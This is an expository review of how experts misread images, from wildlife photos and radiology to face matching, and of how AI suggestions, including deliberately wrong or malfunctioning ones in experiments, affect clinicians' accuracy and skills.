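Knowing the location can also mislead experts. In 2016, somebody photographed a cat near Prince George in British Columbia, farther north than any confirmed bobcat. Eight local biologists split four to four over whether it was a bobcat. When Gooliaff and Hodges showed 27 experts another picture of the same animal without telling them the location, 26 called it a bobcat and one chose "unknown".

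### Would training settle it?

Thornton, King and colleagues (2019) objected in *Reassessing the success of experts and nonexperts* that the test was unrealistically hard. Modern camera traps take several pictures in quick succession, which often show the tail or paws from a better angle, but these experts saw only one. Some of the experts had worked with only one of the two species. Nine of them called an animal a lynx even though the white underside of its tail, a bobcat feature, was plainly visible.

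To support their case, Thornton and colleagues gave 56 students a 15-minute lecture and a booklet on how to tell the cats apart. The students then labelled 40 animals, using three to five photographs of each. All the photographs were taken in summer against forest, conditions that had been among the hardest for the experts. The students' kappa was 0.87, and 97% of their answers matched the researchers' labels.

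A rejoinder, *Error rates in wildlife image classification* (Gooliaff and Hodges, 2019), pointed out that the students' remaining error rate of 3.4% was close to the minimum of 3.8% for the experts in Gooliaff and Hodges' original study. It also noted that about half of the sightings in that study consisted of a single picture. Even a few errors can matter at the edge of a species' range. If they had relied on photographs alone and misidentified a few of the northernmost bobcats, their map would have shown the range ending a couple of hundred kilometres too far south.

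The comparison of 3.4% with 3.8% is unfair to the students, because the experts' rate leaves out the 11% of their answers that were "unknown". The students never used that option and still made no more mistakes than the experts. Thornton and colleagues are therefore probably right that better pictures and a little training help a great deal, but they changed both at once, so their test can't show how much each contributed. They also used their own judgment of the photographs as the reference standard.

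McKibben and Frey tested people on pictures of museum specimens from two similar chipmunk species. Earlier measurements had verified the species of each specimen, and everyone saw three views of each animal. Students and field technicians who used published guides were right 78.2% of the time, while a second group with a purpose-made identification key was right 93.0% of the time. After long practice with feedback, the second group reached 98.8%. That last score may overstate their skill, because the numbers of pictures suggest that they had practised on the same specimens they were tested on.

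Instructions and practice can therefore matter more than job title. McKibben and Frey cite an earlier study in which experts correctly identified only 44.5% of small and medium-sized mammals when similar species lived in the same area.

### Licensed to find newts

Great crested newts are legally protected in the United Kingdom, and anyone who surveys them needs a licence. A misidentification can delay a building project or lead to unnecessary spending on protection. Applicants for a licence need a written reference from someone who already holds one, but they don't have to pass an identification test.

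Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2018), in *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images*, asked 17 licence holders to sort 80 photographs of four newt species. They named 82.7% correctly on average, and individual scores ranged from 43.8% to 93.8%. "Don't know" counted as wrong, which partly explains the lowest score, because that person put 41% of the photographs in the "don't know" pile.

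The licence holders were best at the species their licence covers, naming 96% of the great crested newts correctly. They named only 69% of the palmate newts correctly and identified nearly a quarter as smooth newts, a closely related species. The photographs and their labels came from websites, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. However, the 17 people never unanimously chose a name that differed from a picture's label.

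The participants had between 4 and 26 years of experience. Those with more experience tended to score somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.43), but the trend was not statistically significant, and a group of 17 is too small to rule out a real benefit. The participants' opinions of their own skill did not predict their scores either. All of them rated themselves "good" or "very good", and only one thought they were worse than their peers. When that person did name one of the four species, they were right 95.1% of the time, more often than anyone else.

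## Why do skilled people misread images, and do they know when they have?

To find a tumour on an X-ray, a radiologist has to look near it, recognise it as something other than background, and then decide that it is worth reporting. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine, who pioneered eye tracking in radiology, used eye movements to work out which of these steps had failed. They recorded where radiologists looked while searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round growths that may be cancer. For every nodule a radiologist missed, they checked how long the radiologist's gaze had rested within 2.8 degrees of it, which is about 3 cm on a screen 60 cm away. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives their rules and results:

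| Type of error | Time spent looking near the nodule | Share of misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | None | about 30% |
| Recognition | Less than 0.6 seconds | about 25% |
| Decision | More than 0.6 seconds | about 45% |

The radiologists had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed, often for a long time. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* cites a study in which radiologists looked for more than a second at 65% of the nodules they failed to report.

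The time limit is somewhat arbitrary. Waite and colleagues say researchers set it between half a second and one second, depending on the type of image, so the same miss could count as a recognition error in one study and a decision error in another. A long look also doesn't prove that the radiologist considered the nodule, since a rib in front of it may have held their attention.

Brady divides radiologists' errors differently, into perceptual errors (60–80%) and errors of interpretation (20–40%). The share for interpretation seems too small to include Kundel and Nodine's decision errors because those usually count as perceptual. Hospitals don't normally track radiologists' eyes, so they can't distinguish a nodule that a radiologist never saw from one that the radiologist studied and dismissed.

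The mix of errors also depends on the type of scan. Radiologists read a chest CT by scrolling through a stack of slices, and *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors were fairly uncommon in these scans. Once found, a nodule is easier to judge on CT because no ribs overlap it, but radiologists have far more to search. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, cite a study in which radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, although that portion contained 75% of the nodules.

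Skipping most of an image is part of being an expert. Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, too briefly for them to move their eyes, and the radiologists still classified about 70% correctly. Experts learn where abnormalities usually are and look there first, which makes them likely to miss one in an unusual place.

### The gorilla in the lung

People often fail to notice something in plain view when they are concentrating on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In its best-known medical demonstration, published by Drew and colleagues in 2013, 24 radiologists searched five chest CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) didn't notice it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked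 straight at it. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, add that all 25 people without medical training missed it.

According to Wu and Wolfe, the radiologists looked at the gorilla for about a third of a second on average, so most of these misses were recognition errors. A radiologist searching for small, round, white nodules can look at a large dark shape without registering what it is.

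Radiologists have objected that gorillas don't occur in lungs, so missing one is weak evidence about their work. In a later experiment that used real disease, 50 radiologists searched chest CT scans for nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists didn't report the mass, and 15 didn't report the lymph nodes. Years of experience made no difference to whether they reported these abnormalities.

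Hults and colleagues doubt that this was inattentional blindness in the strict sense, because radiologists know that they should report unexpected disease and may have reserved some attention for it. The distinction matters for hiring, because tests of attention help predict who will do well at an ordinary search but barely predict who will notice something truly unexpected. A hospital therefore can't solve the problem by hiring people who score well on such tests.

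Radiologists can detect lesions in many more patients when told what kind to look for. Hults and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 55.5 patients on average. Since every patient had a lesion, the study couldn't measure how many false alarms the narrower instructions would cause.

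### After the first abnormality

A radiologist who has found one abnormality is more likely to miss another in the same image. Researchers named this "satisfaction of search" in the 1960s because they assumed that radiologists stopped looking once they were satisfied with the first finding. Nobody tested that explanation for about 30 years, and tests since then have had mixed results.

*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence on whether people miss a second target because they stop searching after finding the first. In the first test, radiologists spent as long on X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one, so they evidently hadn't stopped early. In a later study they did spend less time, but they had a 30-second limit and ran out of time on more than 80% of the images. In laboratory searches for simple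 shapes, people rarely stopped right after finding the first target. But those who stopped sooner missed more second targets, so quitting early probably explains some of the misses.

One alternative is that finding a target primes people to look for more of the same. In simulated baggage searches, people missed fewer second items when both were alike, such as two pistols. Another is that keeping the first target in mind uses up attention and memory. People missed fewer second targets when researchers removed the first from the screen after it was found. None of these explanations covers all the results. Adamo and colleagues report that missed second targets may account for up to a third of errors in some kinds of radiology.

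### Why people miss rare things

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether this happens to professionals at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 in one session, in which half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers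 that had been missed during normal work.

The two readings differed in more than the rarity of cancer. The radiologists did one as part of their real work and the other in a test of about three hours that they knew was for a study. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists would, if anything, try harder when they believed the patients were real. That is reasonable, but radiologists at work also face interruptions and a queue of other scans.

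Signal detection theory can explain how someone misses more targets while seeing just as well. Suppose we can express how suspicious each image looks to the reader as a number. The numbers average 0 for images without a target and 2 for images with one. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap. The reader says "present" whenever the number is above some threshold.

With a threshold of 1.0, the reader misses 16% of the targets, because 16% of the images with a target fall more than one standard deviation below their average. The reader also raises false alarms on 16% of the images without a target. Raising the threshold to 1.8 increases misses to 42% and cuts false alarms to 4%. The reader now demands more evidence before reporting a target, but can distinguish the two kinds of image as well as before, because the averages are still 2 apart.

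In 10,000 images with 100 targets, the two thresholds would give these results:

| | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 1.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets missed | 16 | 42 |
| False alarms | 1,571 | 356 |
| All errors | 1,587 | 398 |

The stricter reader makes only a quarter as many errors, so raising the threshold when targets are rare is not foolish. In this model, the threshold that gives the most right answers at prevalence p is

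threshold = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − p) / p]

which is 1.0 when half the images contain a target and 3.3 when 1% do. But a reader with a threshold of 3.3 would miss 90% of the targets. Someone who considers a missed cancer 99 times as bad as a false alarm should keep the threshold at 1.0 even at 1% prevalence. The danger is that readers may drift towards the threshold that makes them right most often, when patients need a lower one.

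A higher threshold probably doesn't explain everything that Evans and colleagues found. If the radiologists had only raised their threshold, the rise in misses from 12% to 30% should have come with a fall in false alarms from 27% to about 10%, but false alarms fell only to 20%. With only 50 normal mammograms, the difference is five cases and could be chance. It could also mean that the radiologists searched less thoroughly at work. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes the effect of rarity as "largely, but not entirely" a change of threshold, and notes that people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare.

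*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, supports the change of threshold as the main explanation. Rarity raised people's thresholds by about 1.8 standard deviations on average and had no reliable effect on how well they distinguished targets from non-targets. Professionals and novices didn't differ reliably. The 1.8 estimate may be too high, because small studies tended to report larger effects, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them.

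Caruso and colleagues also found that telling people after every image whether they were right strengthened the effect. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms a "no", so people learn to say "no" more readily. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) found the same pattern in medical professionals looking for abnormal blood cells, although the professionals' thresholds moved less than those of novices. Without feedback, rarity had little or no effect on either group, but nobody had told these participants how common the abnormal cells were. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer know from experience that it is rare, and don't need feedback to become cautious about reporting it.

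### What the reader already knows

Doctors who order a scan usually tell the radiologist why. *Influence of availability of clinical history on detection of early stroke* (Mullins, Lev and colleagues, 2002) compared CT readings from patients whose request form mentioned a suspected stroke with those whose form didn't. Radiologists detected 52% of strokes when the form mentioned one and 38% when it didn't. Specificity was also higher with the information, at 95% versus 89%, so they did not find more strokes simply by calling more scans positive. The information helped when the image was ambiguous, but on a type of MRI scan that shows early strokes clearly, radiologists detected about 95% with or without it.

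One weakness of the study is that doctors are more likely to write "stroke?" on the form when the symptoms are severe, and severe strokes may be easier to see. Hung, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Clinical History on Interpretation of Computed Tomography for Acute Stroke*, avoided this problem by having three radiologists read the same 100 scans twice, once with a detailed history and once without. They were right on 49% of scans with the history and 47% without it, which is no real difference. But the three were investigators in a stroke study and presumably already knew what to look for. The experiment therefore tested only whether further details help, and knowing that a stroke is suspected may be the most useful part of the history.

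An earlier report can mislead radiologists by anchoring their later readings. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) illustrates this with the case of a 43-year-old woman whose mammogram showed specks of calcium that a radiologist judged benign in 2015. In 2020 a different radiologist noticed that the specks had slowly increased, and a biopsy found ductal carcinoma in situ.

Fingerprint examiners are also open to suggestion. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites an experiment in which examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, since examiners in the FBI's retest changed about 10% of their identifications and exclusions without hearing such information. Stronger evidence comes from a review cited in *The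 effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, which found similar effects in 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines.

Whether an expert should have a piece of information depends on whether it bears on the evidence being examined. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* calls information task-relevant if it changes how likely the marks are to look as they do, assuming either that they came from the same source or that they came from different ones. That a print came from a curved surface is relevant, because the curve may have distorted it. A confession is irrelevant, because it changes how likely the suspect is to be guilty but not how the print should look. If the confession persuades an examiner to call a doubtful print a match, the jury in effect counts the confession twice, because it has also influenced the fingerprint evidence.

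Radiologists are in a different position, because their job is to help reach a diagnosis and the patient's symptoms are legitimate evidence. But a reading informed by those symptoms is no longer an independent check on the doctor's suspicion. A machine's suggestion is also context, and can sway the person reading the image in the same way.

### Tired and hurried readers

Fatigue appears to affect trainees more than senior radiologists. Waite and colleagues cite a study in which trainees found fewer lung nodules on CT after a day's work, while senior radiologists did as well as before. Night shifts are harder on everyone. Radiologists who had worked overnight missed more fractures, raised more false alarms and took longer to look at the fractures.

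In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, Krupinski and colleagues (2010) tested how well 40 radiologists and trainees detected broken bones before and after an ordinary workday. The participants' average AUC, here the chance of rating a broken bone as more suspicious than an unbroken one, fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

Hurrying may do more harm. Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read some CT scans at their normal speed and others twice as fast. They made major misses on 6 of 60 scans at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed. Five radiologists are too few to establish how large the effect is, but anyone who plans a pipeline around the most images a person can review in an hour should take the risk seriously.

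### Do experts know when they are wrong?

A judge is well calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated radiologist is 80% sure of each of 100 diagnoses, about 80 of them will be correct. But even a well-calibrated judge's confidence may not show which judgments are mistakes. Someone who is right 95% of the time and says "95% sure" about every image is perfectly calibrated, but is just as confident about the 5% they get wrong.

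In the MERIDIAN study of fetal brain scans, radiologists were at least 70% certain of 31 of their 40 wrong diagnoses. To tell whether they were overconfident, we would also need to know how certain they were when they were right. If they were at least 70% certain of their diagnoses for, say, 500 of the 570 scans, only about 6% of those diagnoses were wrong, well below the 30% error rate that 70% certainty implies. Even so, rechecking only the less certain diagnoses would have caught at most 9 of the 40 errors.

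Doubt was a more useful warning of error in the test of breast pathologists, but about 46% of their disagreements with the expert panel were on readings for which they wanted no second opinion. Facial examiners did better, since they rarely made confident mistakes.

Confidence can also fall only slightly when a task becomes much harder. Meyer and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, asked 118 doctors to diagnose patients from written descriptions. The doctors were right on 55% of the easier cases and 6% of the harder ones, while their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. Because the doctors worked from text, these numbers may not apply to images.

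People probably also make mistakes in images without noticing because of how they search. A radiologist who never looked at a tumour has no reason to feel unsure about it. People also have a poor memory of where they have looked. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment where people viewed a scene for three seconds and then marked the 12 places they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. If radiologists are similar, they can't reliably tell whether they have searched the whole image.

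Decision errors, by contrast, show up in eye movements, because the radiologist lingered over the spot. In one experiment, showing radiologists where they had looked longest improved their performance on a second reading by 16%. Other kinds of eye-movement feedback have been less successful. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports one such failure.

### When experience can be trusted

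Daniel Kahneman studied how judgment goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters whose quick judgments were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to the right answer, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. They warned that people can feel just as confident when neither condition holds.

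Breast cancer screening meets the first condition reasonably well. Radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues found 88% of the cancers when cancer was common, so the images contain cues that a trained person can use. The problem is feedback on missed cancers. When a radiologist recalls a woman for more tests, the radiologist may learn the result within weeks, but a missed cancer may not come to light for a year or more, perhaps at another hospital. About 3 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, so a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 15 cancers. At the 20–30% miss rates that Evans and colleagues cite, the radiologist would miss only three to five of these a year, and could learn from them only if someone reported them back.

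Passport officers are in a worse position to learn. Faces contain usable cues, because specialist examiners did much better than the officers on the same candidate lists. But if one application in 400 is fraudulent and an officer checks 60 lists a day, the officer sees a fraud about once every seven working days. Officers who let one through will probably never find out. At that rate, eight years in the job provide very little of the practice that Kahneman and Klein had in mind, which may be why length of service made no difference to the officers' scores.

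Immediate feedback on ordinary work might not solve this. An officer who heard "correct" after clearing each of 399 honest applicants would mostly learn to clear the next one, which is the effect Caruso and colleagues found. To learn to spot impostors, officers need to practice on a set of faces that includes many of them.

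## Does seeing the machine's answer change the expert's judgment?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence, such as the image itself, points the other way. Following a machine that is usually right makes sense most of the time, but the bias can cause two kinds of error. A radiologist may recall a healthy woman for tests because software marked a harmless shadow, or miss a cancer because the software marked nothing. The second error is harder to guard against because there is no mark to check.

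Software good enough for hospitals doesn't make many mistakes, so researchers usually plant wrong answers or pick cases that the software got wrong. Their experiments measure how people respond to a machine's mistakes, but not how often people encounter those mistakes at work.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 2023. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a summary from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how it worked. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. They believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each one, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation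 or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists put in the correct category:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, were wrong more than half the time when given a wrong suggestion.

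The gap between the columns doesn't measure only the harm from wrong suggestions. Every reading came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms these radiologists would have got wrong alone, and the right suggestions probably raised the scores in the other column. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. Still, the totals are discouraging. Over all 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones about 71%, while copying every suggestion would have scored 70%.

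### Cancers that the software missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham, tested what happens when commercial AI software misses a cancer. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with the software, which marks suspicious regions and scores each one up to 100. Cameras tracked their eyes both times.

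The researchers deliberately included many of the system's mistakes in the set. The system had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy women. On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the 14 false alarms, their median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it.

The better specificity may be another case of readers following the machine rather than healthy scepticism. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the full paper in *Radiology*, shows a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wanted to recall when they read it without AI. With AI, only two did, even though the system had put three marks on it. The highest score among the marks was 35, which a reader could easily take as reassurance.

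The readers might also just have recalled fewer women the second time, for reasons unrelated to any particular mark. In the signal detection model, raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms from 79% to 61% would lower a sensitivity of 71% to about 51%. The remaining 12-point drop in sensitivity would still need explaining. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) also reports that the readers' eye movements changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, which counts against a general change in behaviour.

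Readers' eye movements changed only slightly. On the cancers that the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. But they missed nearly half of the cancers they had found before, so reduced searching can hardly be the whole explanation. Some readers probably looked at the tumour, were unsure about it, and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

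This was a pilot study. Besides the unusual mix of cases, the limits Hall lists include the use of one company's software and the readers' limited experience with AI. With ten readers and 14 missed cancers, the true drop could be well above or below 32 points.

Other evidence suggests that AI changes where radiologists look. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This focus helps when the AI marks the right areas, but it could make a cancer elsewhere in the breast easier to miss.

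In ordinary screening, the gains can outweigh the losses. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and specificity was the same. The trial measured the net effect of the software's right and wrong answers, so it does not rule out a large drop in radiologists' sensitivity on the few cancers that the software misses.

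### Scores and stories beside a face

Facial recognition systems often score how closely each candidate resembles the person in the submitted image. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* tested whether such scores sway people. Its 149 participants, all members of the public, compared a robber's face from a security camera with three candidates, none of whom was the robber. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84.

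Participants rated whichever face had the highest score as looking most like the robber. They gave it 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest score. But the scores didn't change whom they picked. Of the 110 participants who picked someone, 34.5% picked the face with a score of 98 and 33.6% picked the face with a score of 84.

Biographical notes did change the choice. In a second task with different faces, the researchers randomly assigned notes describing one candidate as having past convictions for similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time and one as a military veteran. Of the 84 people who chose somebody, 51% chose the man with past convictions. This does not establish that notes mislead people more than scores do, because all the faces with notes were Black and all the faces with scores were White, while most participants were White. People find it harder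 to match faces of another race, and they are more easily swayed when a judgment is hard.

A machine's ranking appears to influence professionals too. The same paper describes an experiment in which Dror and colleagues (2012) shuffled the candidate lists from a fingerprint search before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

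### Overruling a better judge

People also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's correct answer. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which 101 people judged 84 pairs of faces on their own and another 84 after seeing the answer of a simulated face-matching system. The system was right on 82 of the 84 pairs. Its help raised participants' accuracy from 76% to 85%, but they would have scored almost 98% by copying all its answers.

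At 85% accuracy, the average participant got between 12 and 13 pairs wrong. At most two of those mistakes could have come from accepting the system's errors, so at least ten must have come from overruling a correct answer.

Participants who said they would prefer a computer's help to a person's improved by 13 percentage points, while those who preferred a person's help improved by less than 6. In a new experiment with 160 people and a 95% accurate system, those with more trust in automation again gained more. On average they still did worse than the system alone, although a few people scored 100%. Trust helps when the system is nearly always right, but it would do harm if the system began to fail.

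Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used a real face recognition system and added no artificial errors. The researchers told participants that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier tests. It judged all 160 pairs of faces correctly, and no participant matched that score.

The participants in these face-matching experiments were not professional examiners, but doctors can also make little use of good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model, scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

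Automation bias and the rejection of good advice both come from difficulty telling which of the machine's answers are wrong. A person who can't tell will accept some wrong answers and overrule some right ones, whatever their general level of trust. Raising or lowering that trust doesn't remove the difficulty.

### A machine that breaks down

Software can also get worse after people have learned to rely on it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), tested whether doctors would notice. Their experiment used heartbeat recordings instead of images, although the screen also showed graphs of the sound. They call all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

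Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. The researchers told participants the system had been 96% accurate in testing. In fact it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the graphs also came from different recordings than the sounds, as a further clue that something was wrong.

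Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They must still have overruled the system often in the last block, because copying it there would have scored zero. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the system's answer and could then revise their classification. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique because it makes people think about the evidence before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends forming a view first as the easiest protection available.

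Judging first didn't help here. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, about the same as chance, while those who saw the advice first were right 65% of the time. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings in the block, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, and the two groups did not differ overall.

Having participants judge before they saw the advice did show how it caused mistakes. Their initial answers did not become significantly less accurate from block to block, even when the graphs no longer matched the sounds, but accuracy fell when they revised those answers. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell, although these were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had heard about the 96% accuracy doubted themselves before they doubted the machine.

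Real malfunctions might be harder to notice, because few systems would go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a slow decline gives fewer clues. But they might also be easier to notice, because doctors at work can examine the patient and ask colleagues, and a hospital can monitor the software's results over thousands of cases.

### Second readers who overruled the AI

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested what happens when AI replaces the first reader. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw boxes around the areas the first reader had found suspicious. The first reader was the AI in about half the cases and one of five other radiologists in the rest, and the boxes looked the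 same either way.

The odds of a second reader correcting a wrong opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from the AI as when it came from a radiologist. Automation bias would have the opposite effect. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was human or AI (19% of cases, against 14% when they didn't know).

In most of the additional corrections, second readers rejected the AI's false alarms. The researchers had set the AI to find as many cancers as the human first readers, and at that setting it raised many more false alarms than they did. Some of these were easy to dismiss. Second readers rejected 63% of the marks on large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses. So they may have corrected the AI more often because its mistakes were easier to spot, not because they were more suspicious of AI. That would also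 explain why the effect also appeared when they didn't know who had read first.

Scepticism also led the second readers to dismiss 13 of the AI's correct marks on cancers. They were better at correcting the AI's errors than a radiologist's, but the AI made more errors. Final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

Second readers cleared 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) from human and AI first readers combined, and caught 20 of the 52 cancers those first readers missed (38%). The missed cancers may have been harder to see, but a false alarm also shows the second reader where the mistake is.

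### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies disappears when we separate false alarms from missed cancers. Readers in the Nottingham study and second readers in the study by Sossavi and colleagues rejected many of the machine's wrong marks. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues followed wrong suggestions more readily, perhaps because two categories on a scale are harder to tell apart than a tumour and a harmless calcium deposit.

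The machine's error rate probably also affects how often experts follow its mistakes, though it is hard to say whether laboratory results overstate or understate the problem. The AI was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and on 28 of 60 in the Nottingham study. Seeing that many mistakes may make people wary, and if so, they would be more likely to follow a better system's rare mistakes than these participants were. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that experienced radiologists who are used to good software might overlook a change in its performance after an update.

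How a machine presents its answer also affects how people use it. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, participants were equally accurate whether they saw a similarity score or only the word "match" or "mismatch". But when they saw only the word, they said "same person" more readily and were overconfident about difficult pairs. People who see a score can at least tell when it is close to the threshold.

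Some systems show a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study in which heatmaps cut the share of manipulated cases that misled junior readers from 41.7% to 20.0%. Among senior radiologists, about one in six manipulated cases still led to a biased decision. Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the software found something but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

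Inexperienced people are generally easier to mislead. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology trainees on breast cases that came with an AI estimate of cancer risk. They chose the right next step in 84% of readings when the estimate was right and 67% when it was deliberately wrong. Early-stage trainees accounted for the decline, while advanced trainees did about as well either way. But the experienced readers in the Nottingham study missed far more cancers when the software marked nothing, so seniority may protect better against a wrong estimate than against a missing mark.

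It can also be hard to tell automation bias from sensible use of advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology trainees explained why they had changed their reading after seeing the AI's output. When they changed a mammogram's category, some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. Their confidence was then no longer separate evidence that the reading was right, because it came partly from the AI.

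### Does skill fade?

People who rely on a machine for long enough may get worse at the task itself. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of those before and 22.4% of those after. If the patients were similar, the doctors missed the adenomas of about one in five patients they would previously have diagnosed.

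Sánchez classes the result as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, because comparing two periods can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed between them. The patients may have differed, for example, if doctors used AI for those they were more worried about, which would leave fewer adenomas to find in the others.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

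| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

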